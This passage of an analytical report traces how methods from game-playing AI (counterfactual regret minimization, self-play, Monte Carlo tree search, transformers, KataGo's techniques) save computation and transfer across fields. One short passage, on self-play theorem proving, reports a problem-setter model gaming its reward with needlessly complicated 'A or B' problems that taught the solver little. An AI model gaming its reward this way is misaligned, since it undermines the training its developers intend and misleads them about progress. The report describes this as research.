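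The solving method is a separate technique from the grouping. Counterfactual regret minimization, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), makes a program play against itself many times. At every information set, the program keeps a running total for each action a. This total, the regret R(a), is how much more the program would have won by always taking that action than by following the strategies it used. The calculation weights each situation by the probability that chance and the opponents would lead there, as if the player had been trying to reach it. The program then picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

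probability of a = max(R(a), 0) / sum of max(R(b), 0) over all actions b

If the regrets are −2 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising, the program never folds, calls 75% of the time and raises 25% of the time. If no regret is positive, it can choose at random. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

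Nothing in this procedure refers to cards. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* describes a cut-down two-player hold'em with about 16 million information sets, which the method can solve without grouping. Larger games fit into memory only with the buckets, but the mathematical guarantee then covers only the reduced game.

Libratus combined the two techniques with a third, further solving during play. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, winning by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). It grouped no hands in the first two betting rounds. In the third it merged about 55 million possibilities into 2.5 million buckets, and in the fourth about 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. The solution to this reduced game, which they call the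 blueprint, was detailed for the early rounds but approximate for the later ones. When a hand reached the later rounds, Libratus built a finer abstraction of that part of the game and solved it on the spot.

Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019. It computed a blueprint by playing against copies of itself, then searched a few moves ahead in a finer abstraction, considering between 1 and 14 bet sizes at a time. Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, describes the new search as the main breakthrough. The blueprint took 12,400 core-hours. If Claudico's "several months" were three, its solution took about 2 million core-hours, roughly 170 times as many. That ratio is not a compute-equivalent gain, because the programs played different games on different processors. But it suggests that much of the saving came from better solving and search.

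Brown and Sandholm, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, describe the techniques in Libratus as "not specific to poker". That is a fair description of the solver and the search. Pluribus had both general and poker-specific code. Its developers disclosed, in a statement reproduced in *Let's Read*, that most of the program was game-solving code from Sandholm's laboratory. Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table* adds that the rest included poker-specific code written for the project.

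The finished buckets don't transfer even to other kinds of poker. Omaha players receive four private cards, which gives 270,725 possible starting hands, and a table of two-card hands has no entry for any of them. In lowball the weakest hand wins, so hands from the top bucket belong at the bottom. A researcher can often rerun the same grouping procedure under the new rules, as with endgame tables, but sometimes the measurements have to change too. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) groups shared cards by the straights and flushes they could lead to and by the sum of their ranks. These measurements would need rethinking for a game that ranks hands differently.

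Researchers have continued to work on hold'em groupings. Many programs group hands only by their future prospects and ignore how each hand developed, which can put very different hands into the same bucket. *KrwEmd* (2025) restores some of that history and finds that it helps. Other researchers have replaced the buckets with neural networks. ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues described in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), estimates the value of a situation with a network trained by self-play, but it still considers only a few bet sizes.

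### Rewards and scripts in video games

Dota 2 is a video game played by two teams of five, and a match lasts around 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in 2019, made about 20,000 decisions per match. A program that learns only from the final result gets little information about which decisions mattered.

OpenAI's solution was a shaped reward, which gives points for progress along the way. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the weights, which team members who knew the game chose. Winning earned 5 points, dying lost 1, and each unit of gold earned 0.006, so 500 gold was worth 3 points. The program then subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so hurting the opponents counted as much as helping its own side.

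OpenAI tested the value of shaping on an earlier program for one-against-one matches. *OpenAI Five* (2018) reports that a version rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo, while the best version with shaped rewards reached 90. Longer training could sometimes replace a hand-designed reward. The team had used a special reward to teach the one-against-one program "creep blocking", or standing in front of friendly computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down. A two-against-two version later learned this without the special reward after someone left it training during a holiday.

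Handwritten scripts, rather than learning, decided the order in which OpenAI Five bought items and abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers items. Berner and colleagues believed that learning could eventually improve on these scripts, but the program beat the champions while still using them. It also played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

DeepMind's AlphaStar got its game-specific help from human players. StarCraft II players build up a base and an army, and the sequence in which they do so is called a build order. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained the program to imitate human games. When it later trained against versions of itself, they often gave it a list of the first 20 units and buildings from a human game and rewarded it for staying close to that list. A program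 exploring on its own would rarely find a plan that succeeds only after dozens of correct steps.

AlphaStar relied heavily on human data. In ablations, a version trained without any was far weaker, and adding the build-order statistics to a version that started from imitation made it stronger. Imitation alone produced a program ranked above 84% of human players, while the finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8%.

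Gold weights and build orders apply only to their own games, although reward shaping and imitation are general methods. OpenAI retired its program in 2019 without replacing the scripts. Minecraft offers better evidence about learning without human help. No entry in the 2020 MineRL contest found a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which found diamonds without recordings of human play, using the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks. It still relied on one piece of game knowledge, a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way.

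### "The Bitter Lesson" and its exceptions

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method based on search and learning overtakes the program as computation becomes cheaper. Plaat arranges his history of game programs in much the same order, from methods that need rules of thumb for a particular game to methods that learn their own.

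Handwritten chess evaluation is a very good example of Sutton's pattern. Deep Blue, which he also cites, is a weaker one because, by Hsu's account, its team put chess knowledge ahead of speed after losing to Kasparov. Deep Blue did search on a massive scale, but Sutton presents it as a victory for such search over researchers who wanted to use human understanding of chess.

The first programs to reach the top in several of these games, including Deep Blue, Libratus and AlphaStar, also used game knowledge. Sometimes that knowledge helped train the networks that replaced it, as with Stockfish's first networks. Stockfish's developers can now train on more than 100 billion positions scored by Lc0, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

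Stockfish still uses chess knowledge. Version 18 added inputs that show the network which pieces are under threat, although by 2023 the developers had given up hope that the handwritten code would supply useful inputs. People chose to give the network this information, but training determines how much it counts. Version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, but it also had a better search, so the inputs' share of the gain is unclear.

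The main published objection to Sutton came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Brooks argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks, including the assumptions built into convolutional ones, and into collecting and labeling the training data. He doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper fast enough, and proposed judging a solution by its total cost, including human effort.

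Brooks's doubt about computation is harder to defend now that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. His point about design is stronger. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's type of network suits Go better than chess, because Go's rules are the same all over the board. But the same design also worked in chess and shogi, so it is a much more general human contribution than a table of piece values.

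Counting only the computation needed to train a program to a modest level of play can make replacing handwritten knowledge with learning look like a step backwards. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized processors to generate its training games, while a handwritten evaluation function needs almost no training computation. But that count omits the decades that programmers spent writing and tuning the rules, so it makes game-specific techniques look more efficient than they were.

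## Methods that spread: self-play, learned search and transformers

The methods that replaced handwritten game knowledge have much wider uses. Self-play began in checkers and backgammon and is now used to train language models. Learned search, in which a trained neural network guides a program's look-ahead through possible moves, grew out of Go and has since helped to find mathematical proofs. Transformers, by contrast, were developed for machine translation and later applied to chess. These transfers make AI more efficient in several fields, but they also make it easy to miss a gain or count it twice when measuring progress.

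### Self-play from checkers to chess

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already practising against itself in the 1950s. Samuel chose by hand which features of a position mattered, and practice adjusted only their weights. Plaat recounts that TD-Gammon, a backgammon program Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, trained a whole neural network, though a small one.

The "TD" stands for temporal difference. After each move, the program compared its new estimate of the winning chances with its estimate from the previous move. If the estimate rose from 0.60 to 0.70, training raised the earlier estimate a little. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the newer estimate. Over many games, the final results influenced the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

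Chess took longer. Silver and colleagues review several chess programs that learned from self-play. One started with random piece values and learned from there, and Giraffe, from 2015, reached roughly the level of an international master. But all of them kept alpha-beta search and the extensions programmers had added over the years.

AlphaZero did without alpha-beta too. Its training loop has five steps:

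1. The network starts with random settings. For any position, it outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).
2. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, which are short explorations of how the game might continue. The share of simulations that begin with a given move is π.
3. The program picks a move at random in proportion to π and carries on until the game ends. The result, z, is −1, 0 or 1.
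4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

Step 4 minimizes the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves, θ is the list of the network's settings, and the last term discourages extreme settings. Suppose a position has two moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, but 60% of the simulations begin with the first. The middle term is then about 1.05, and it would fall to 0.67 if the network matched the simulations. The loop works because a search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Copying the search improves the network, and a better network then guides a better search.

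AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. That ratio doesn't measure a compute-equivalent gain, because AlphaZero's large network does far more arithmetic per position and the two programs ran on different kinds of processor.

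### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaZero was the third of four DeepMind programs, each of which needed less knowledge of its game than the one before. The first, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had first learned from thousands of human games, and its inputs included some features its developers had designed by hand. It used one network to choose moves and another to predict the winner, and it also judged positions by playing fast, random games to the end.

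*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that dropped the human games, the handmade inputs and the random games, and merged the two networks into one. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on 4 of Google's specialized processors, compared with 48 for the older version, though part of that reduction came from better hardware. The result shows that a program could do without the human knowledge, but not how much that knowledge had contributed, because the learning algorithm improved at the same time.

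AlphaGo Zero still used a trick specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect play, so the program could turn each position into eight training examples. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forwards and castling differs on the two sides. AlphaZero therefore did not use the trick, even for Go. It also allowed for draws and used the same search settings in every game, apart from one that depends on the typical number of legal moves. It still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

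Silver and colleagues list the game knowledge that AlphaZero kept. It had the exact rules, which it used to simulate moves and recognize the end of a game. Its inputs and outputs were laid out like the board, and some inputs recorded rule details such as the right to castle. Its developers also supplied the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. Replacing the board-shaped output with a plain list of moves gave almost the same final result, though training was slightly slower.

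Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), looks ahead without using the game's rules. Its network has three functions. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts good moves and the final result, as AlphaZero's network does. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies the second function three times. The hidden states need not resemble a board, because the network is trained only to predict moves, results and rewards accurately.

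| Program | Knowledge it dropped | Knowledge it kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | – | Human games, handmade inputs, Go's rules and symmetries |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, handmade inputs | Go's rules and symmetries, search settings tuned for Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Symmetries, most game-specific settings | Rules, board-shaped inputs and outputs, typical game length and number of moves |
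| MuZero (2019) | Rules during look-ahead | Board-shaped inputs, separate settings for board games and Atari |

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's design was unsuitable. Its median score on the Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's after 20 billion frames of play, while the best earlier program scored 1,921% after 37.5 billion. A measure based only on chess would record almost no gain from AlphaZero to MuZero, because nearly all the improvement was in the range of problems the method could handle.

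Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Looking ahead also helped it much less in Atari than in Go, and Atari results improved little beyond about 100 simulations per move.

### Self-play for language models

A language model can play games in text and can also set itself problems. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. One model plays both sides, writes out its reasoning before every move, and receives a reward only when the game ends. Some roles, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, are easier than others, so the method subtracts the average past result for that role from each new result. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

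The skills carried over to other tasks. Self-play on the three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been through the first stage of training, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2 points. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore have come from habits that almost any further training would teach, such as reasoning at length and finishing with a clear answer.

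*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the opponent with a problem-setter. A single model writes short computer programs and then answers questions about them. It might have to predict a program's output from its input, or find an input that produces a given output. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. If the model solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, it earns a reward of 1 − s for having set the task, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. This discourages both trivial and impossible tasks.

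Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model improved by 10.9 points in mathematics, although its self-play used only coding tasks. The "zero" in the paper's title applies only to the self-play stage because, unlike AlphaZero, all of these models had already learned from a great deal of human text.

The problem-setter can also learn to earn rewards without setting useful problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. During long runs, the problem-setter began producing needlessly complicated statements that earned rewards but taught the solver little. Eventually, more than 80% of its problems had conclusions of the form "A or B". To prevent this, the researchers had a copy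 of the model score each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the solver had not yet proved.

With this guide, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of 3,323 target theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts per theorem. The comparison overstates the efficiency gain, because the small model had trained on those same theorems and made 6.3 million generations, or about 1,900 per theorem. The guide also reintroduced human judgement, since the researchers read the generated problems, noted their flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize them.

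*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) came closer to AlphaZero's starting point. It began with two untrained networks. One writes programs in a minimal programming language, and the other learns to predict the byte strings those programs produce. The first network earns more reward when its programs push the second in the direction it has recently been learning. Random noise is hard to predict but gives no consistent direction, so it earns little.

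The second network never trained on natural data, though the researchers used some text and DNA to choose training settings. Its predictions of text, images, speech and DNA improved steadily as self-play used more computation. Progress was much slower with programs drawn at random from the same language, so the adaptive choice of programs mattered. The researchers report a rate of improvement comparable to training on natural data, but this does not show how far behind the self-play network starts.

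Self-play has carried over to language models, but its transferable gain is still hard to quantify because results such as SPIRAL's are test scores, not savings in computation.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero's simulations are a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which was developed in computer Go in 2006. Plaat, who had worked on chess and checkers programs as a student, describes the method as a shock to a generation that had learned to make programs consider every move.

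The method builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. To evaluate that position, early Go programs played random moves to the end of the game, whereas AlphaZero uses its network's estimate of the outcome. The program then uses the result to update the running average for every move along the path.

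The selection rule decides which move counts as promising. A standard early version picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + k √(ln N / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, n(a) is their number, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and k is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with few trials. The rule comes from the mathematics of gambling machines with unknown payouts, so it was an import itself. AlphaZero's version adds the network's probability P(a):

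Q(a) + k P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Take k = 1.5, results between 0 and 1, and 100 simulations so far:

| Move | Average result Q | Network's probability P | Trials n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.3 | 36 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.00 |

The next simulation tries C, despite its poor average, because C has had only four trials. If C's average is still 0.40 after seven more trials, its score falls to about 0.66 and the search returns to A.

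Silver and colleagues suggest that this kind of search suits neural networks because averaging cancels out many of their errors, while alpha-beta can carry the largest error back to the root of the tree. That can't be the whole explanation, since Stockfish later did very well with a network inside an alpha-beta search.

The selection rule can apply to any problem whose solution is a sequence of choices, because it doesn't refer to Go or require an opponent. It soon proved useful in general game playing, a contest in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and have to play it without game-specific preparation.

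The method also spread beyond games. Schrittwieser and colleagues cite chemical synthesis, where a chemist plans how to make a molecule by working backwards to ingredients that are for sale, as a practical success of look-ahead planning. The system they cite used learned search without self-play. Its tree search treats each backward reaction as a move and uses networks trained on published reactions to choose which ones to try. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites an application of MuZero to video compression, where the program sets how much data to use for each part of a video.

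DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) applied AlphaZero's approach to matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. It treats the search for a faster procedure as a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the multiplication, and ends when the table contains only zeros. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the table and corresponds to one multiplication in the procedure. For four-by-four matrices, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a procedure with 47 multiplications, while the best previously known used 49. Adapting AlphaZero's approach took considerable work, because DeepMind had to design a new network for these tables and supply artificial practice examples.

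AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, combined a language model with AlphaZero's training method to write proofs in Lean. It trained on millions of problem statements and solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Lean checker reliably determined whether each attempt had succeeded, as the rules had done in chess.

### Poker search and reasoning models

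Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are also connected to games. Noam Brown, one of the two developers of the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, later worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. He has used all three systems to argue that extra thinking time can replace an enormous amount of training. This history supports the claim that poker influenced reasoning models, but it does not show that o1 uses the poker programs' algorithms.

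The algorithms have little in common. Libratus looks for an equilibrium between two players' strategies, whereas a reasoning model produces text and has no opponent's strategy to solve when it works on an algebra problem. Liu and colleagues describe how o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. DeepSeek also reported that it tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1 but did not get it to work well.

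The poker algorithm did not even carry over to some other games with hidden information. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain that the computation it needs grows with the number of things a player might be hiding. A Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

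So a forecaster could reasonably count poker research among the work that led to reasoning models. But it would be a mistake to multiply an estimate for language models by the savings measured in poker, because the language models' own results already reflect any computation that reasoning saves.

### Ataraxos and the cost of Stratego

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learns from scratch by self-play, using methods that work even with large amounts of hidden information. Self-play in such games often cycles, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. To prevent this, Ataraxos makes large updates and strongly favours varied play early in training, then gradually reduces both.

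During a game, a separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples possible arrangements from these predictions, simulates play after each candidate move, and then makes one more training-style update that applies only to the current decision. The search therefore extends the training method, and it doesn't require a list of every arrangement the opponent could have.

In 2025, the Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its main training run used 16 Nvidia H100 processors for a week, and the guessing network used 4 more for four days. Together they took about 3,100 processor-hours and cost a few thousand dollars. DeepMind had spent millions of dollars on an earlier Stratego program that did not reach the level of the best humans.

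Ataraxos's main training run cost about 1/500 as much as that program's and used 1/30 as many games. The 500-fold saving is the product of a factor of 30 from needing fewer games and a factor of about 17 from making each game cheaper. The factor of 30 mostly reflects better learning. The factor of 17 is only partly algorithmic, because it includes newer hardware and a custom simulator that can update millions of Stratego boards a second. It is also partly specific to Stratego, since the simulator is built for that game's rules. The comparison doesn't account for Ataraxos being much stronger than its predecessor.

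Unusually, the researchers tested the same techniques on other games. The resulting programs beat top players at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, and the best existing programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. They also set a new record in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and the two-player version took about a hundredth of the computation used for the previous record. This is strong evidence that much of the gain transfers to other games with hidden information. The evidence is weaker for problems outside games, because Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately.

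### Transformers arrive in chess

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. It splits its input into tokens and uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each token should draw on every other. The chess engine Lc0 originally used the same type of convolutional network as AlphaZero but later moved to transformers, with each of the 64 squares as a token. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Lc0 still trains on self-play games and chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search. Lc0 now combines these two methods from game research with one from language research.

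Transformers needed some adaptation to work well in chess. The distance between two words in a sentence helps indicate whether they are related, but distance is a less reliable guide on a chessboard, where a bishop on a1 has more to do with a piece on h8 than with one on a2. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) finds that a chess transformer's strength depends heavily on how its attention mechanism represents the positions of the squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes Lc0's main departure from a standard transformer, called smolgen, which adds attention scores calculated from the whole board. Lc0 also presents every position from the point of view of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn that White and Black follow the same rules.

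The newest version, in *Chessformer* (2026), represents the squares with a method called Geometric Attention Bias. Its largest network has 191 million parameters. Lc0 engines with this network won several elite computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. In a separate comparison with Lc0's established convolutional network, the transformer's advantage carried over to the complete engine. This comparison is better evidence of what the transformer contributed, because tournament results also depend on hardware and search.

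These networks also play well without searching ahead during play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) credits BT4, an Lc0 transformer, with grandmaster strength when it plays the move its network prefers. The paper's own match is weak support for that, since BT4 won five games against one player rated a little above 2,100, well below grandmaster level. Lc0's networks also still rely on search in training, where they learn to predict which moves a tree search would favour, so much of the computation for search has moved from play into training.

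In language modelling, the transformer's contribution is easier to measure. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods made training 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, at the scale of 2023's largest models:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
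| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |

The second change corrected an early rule that had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The gains from the first two changes grow with the amount of computation, so at a much smaller scale, around 10¹⁶ operations, all the changes together might give only a 20-fold gain.

The share of progress that depends on scale could be even higher. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the remaining 2.6x includes a fixed 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Two other studies found gains of 7x and 20x from that design, and both found that the gain grew with scale.

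None of these factors can be applied to chess. The factor of 352 comes from comparing transformers with LSTMs at predicting text, whereas transformers in chess replaced convolutional networks, on a board that always has 64 squares. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also seems to grow with scale in speech, according to earlier work that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

### Counting a method that moves

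Measuring a method only in the field where it began misses whatever it saves in other fields. Go ratings don't reflect the matrix multiplication algorithms that AlphaTensor found. Someone who judged game research's contribution to AI by the history of computer Go would undercount Monte Carlo tree search, even if they measured its effect on Go carefully.

Imported methods create the opposite error. Suppose that over some period chess programs became 12 times more efficient, including a factor of 3 from transformers, and language models became 100 times more efficient, including a factor of 20 from transformers. Multiplying the two totals gives 1,200, but no developer gained more than a factor of 100. The product also counts transformers twice, as a factor of 60 (3 × 20).

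Gains multiply only when they apply one after another to the same task. To average gains across fields, a forecaster can average their logarithms, which gives a factor of about 35 in this example if the fields have equal weight. Transformers should count in both fields for this average, because both saved computation. But someone estimating how often researchers make a discovery of this size should count the transformer once, in the field that invented it. Otherwise chess would appear to have produced a large gain with very little research.

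### General methods become specialized again

These corrections are complicated because methods usually change when they move between fields. Plaat observed in 2020 that the move from specific to general methods in games was then "partly undone by domain-specific performance tuning". Monte Carlo tree search, for example, needed no knowledge of Go, but programmers soon added Go patterns to make its random games more realistic. Plaat considers such additions essential and says the general framework alone rarely produces a champion. He also notes that AlphaZero amounts to three nearly identical systems, each trained separately, since a network trained on Go can't play chess.

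Later programs fit this pattern. Lc0's developers changed the transformer's attention to suit a chessboard. Ataraxos has a simulator for Stratego and a separate network for arranging the pieces. The theorem-proving system of Bailey and colleagues depends on a guide whose instructions they refined by hand. MuZero is a partial exception because it needed fewer facts about its games than AlphaZero did, but its developers still chose different settings for Atari and board games.

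When researchers apply a general method to a new field, the measured gain combines the effects of the method and of local adjustments. In chess, the gain from transformers comes partly from attention, which translation researchers invented, and partly from chess programmers' changes to how the transformer represents the board. An ablation can separate the two effects by comparing an unmodified transformer, an adapted one and the network they replaced, all trained with the same amount of computation.

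## Splitting one program's gain into general and Go-specific parts

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, removed six improvements from the Go program KataGo, one at a time, and measured how much more slowly it learned without each. Wu classed four of them as general and two as specific to Go. These measurements and labels make KataGo's gain unusually easy to split into general and Go-specific parts, though the result still depends on some debatable choices.

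### Where the factor of 50 comes from

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Wu compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), ELF had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Facebook trained ELF on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo trained on about 27 GPUs of the same type for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and then won 239 of 400 games against ELF. ELF's training used about 53 times as many GPU-years as KataGo's, a ratio Wu rounds to 50.

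Wu also made a rougher estimate that leaves out differences in hardware and engineering. It multiplies the number of positions each network evaluated during self-play by the network's size, taken as the number of blocks (groups of layers) times the square of the number of channels (values stored for each point on the board). KataGo began with 6 blocks and 96 channels and grew in three steps to 20 blocks and 256 channels, the size of ELF's network. An evaluation by the smallest network therefore counts about a twenty-fourth as much as one by the largest. This estimate also put KataGo ahead by a factor of about 50.

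Against Leela Zero, a Go program trained by volunteers over several years, the factor was only about 10. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, had earlier reported that a shorter run gained a factor of up to 5 over Leela Zero at strong professional level, and almost 100 in some earlier parts of training. Wu attributes part of the large early gain to bugs in the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training.

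### Four techniques that Wu calls general

A game of Go gives the network only one result to learn from, so playing more games with shorter searches would improve its estimates of who is winning. But its choice of moves improves only when searches are long enough to find something better than its first guess. Wu's compromise, playout cap randomization, varies the length of the search. At first, KataGo ran 600 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on positions with the long search. That averages 225 simulations per move. With the same computation, KataGo finishes about 2.7 times as many games as it would with 600 simulations on every move, and still gets two-thirds as many fully searched positions.

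The second technique, forced playouts with target pruning, improves exploration. Self-play programs add random noise to the network's move probabilities so that they sometimes try moves the network rates as unlikely. Wu noticed that a good move could look bad on its first simulation and never get another. KataGo therefore gives each such move, once tried, at least √(2PN) simulations, where P is its probability after the noise and N is the total number of simulations so far. With P = 0.01 and N = 600, the move gets at least four. Most of these moves really are bad, and the network would normally learn to imitate the extra simulations spent on them. To prevent this, KataGo subtracts those simulations before training, unless the search found the move to be good.

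Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from nearby points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Global pooling changes the network so that it computes averages and maximums over the whole board and uses them in the calculation at every point. This helps in Go because of the ko rule, which prevents a player from immediately recapturing a stone in certain positions. The player can first make a threat elsewhere, so a local fight may depend on the rest of the board. Wu expects global pooling to help in other strategy games too, because strong players prefer simple moves everywhere when they are ahead. Image-recognition researchers had already used a similar idea.

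KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's reply. The program never uses this prediction to choose a move, but the extra task makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in its limited training data. Facebook researchers had earlier used the same idea in a Go program that learned to predict moves from recorded games.

### Two techniques tied to Go

At the end of a game of Go, the players count the points they occupy or surround. KataGo learns to predict who will own each point and the winning margin. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but its ownership predictions for that corner will be badly wrong, so the network can correct itself after fewer games.

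KataGo also receives some facts about the Go position as inputs, so its network doesn't have to compute them from the stones. These inputs mark stones with few liberties (the empty points next to a group), areas that are safe even if their owner never responds to an attack, and stones the opponent can capture in a ladder (a series of forced moves that can run across the board). Wu tested these inputs together with two small shortcuts for finishing games sooner.

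### Multiplying the factors

Each ablation run lasted about two days. In that time the full version of KataGo reached 1,329 Elo, while the version without global pooling reached 1,153. The full version had reached 1,153 with 1/1.60 as much training, so Wu credits global pooling with a factor of 1.60.

| Technique removed | Wu's label | Elo without it | Factor | Share of total (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
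| Varied search length | General | 1,242 | 1.37 | 14% |
| Forced playouts with target pruning | General | 1,276 | 1.25 | 10% |
| Global pooling | General | 1,153 | 1.60 | 21% |
| Opponent-reply prediction | General | 1,255 | 1.30 | 12% |
| Ownership and score targets | Go-specific | 1,139 | 1.65 | 23% |
| Go inputs and shortcuts | Go-specific | 1,168 | 1.55 | 20% |

Wu published the ratings, the factors and their product, which is about 9.1. This report uses Wu's figures to calculate the shares in the table and the later splits, which do not appear in the paper.

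General: 1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30 ≈ 3.56

Go-specific: 1.65 × 1.55 ≈ 2.56

Together: 3.56 × 2.56 ≈ 9.1

Dividing the credit by how much computation each group saves gives different answers depending on which group is added first. Suppose training takes 100 units of computation without any of the six techniques. Adding the general ones reduces this to 28, and then adding the Go-specific ones reduces it to 11. The general techniques have saved 72 of the 89 units, or 81%. If the Go-specific techniques are added first, the computation falls from 100 to 39 and then to 11, and the general techniques get credit for only 32%.

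Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A factor of 9.1 is about 3.2 doublings of efficiency. The general techniques account for 1.8 of these and the Go-specific ones for 1.4, regardless of which are added first. The split is therefore about 57% general and 43% Go-specific.

### Are ownership targets really specific to Go?

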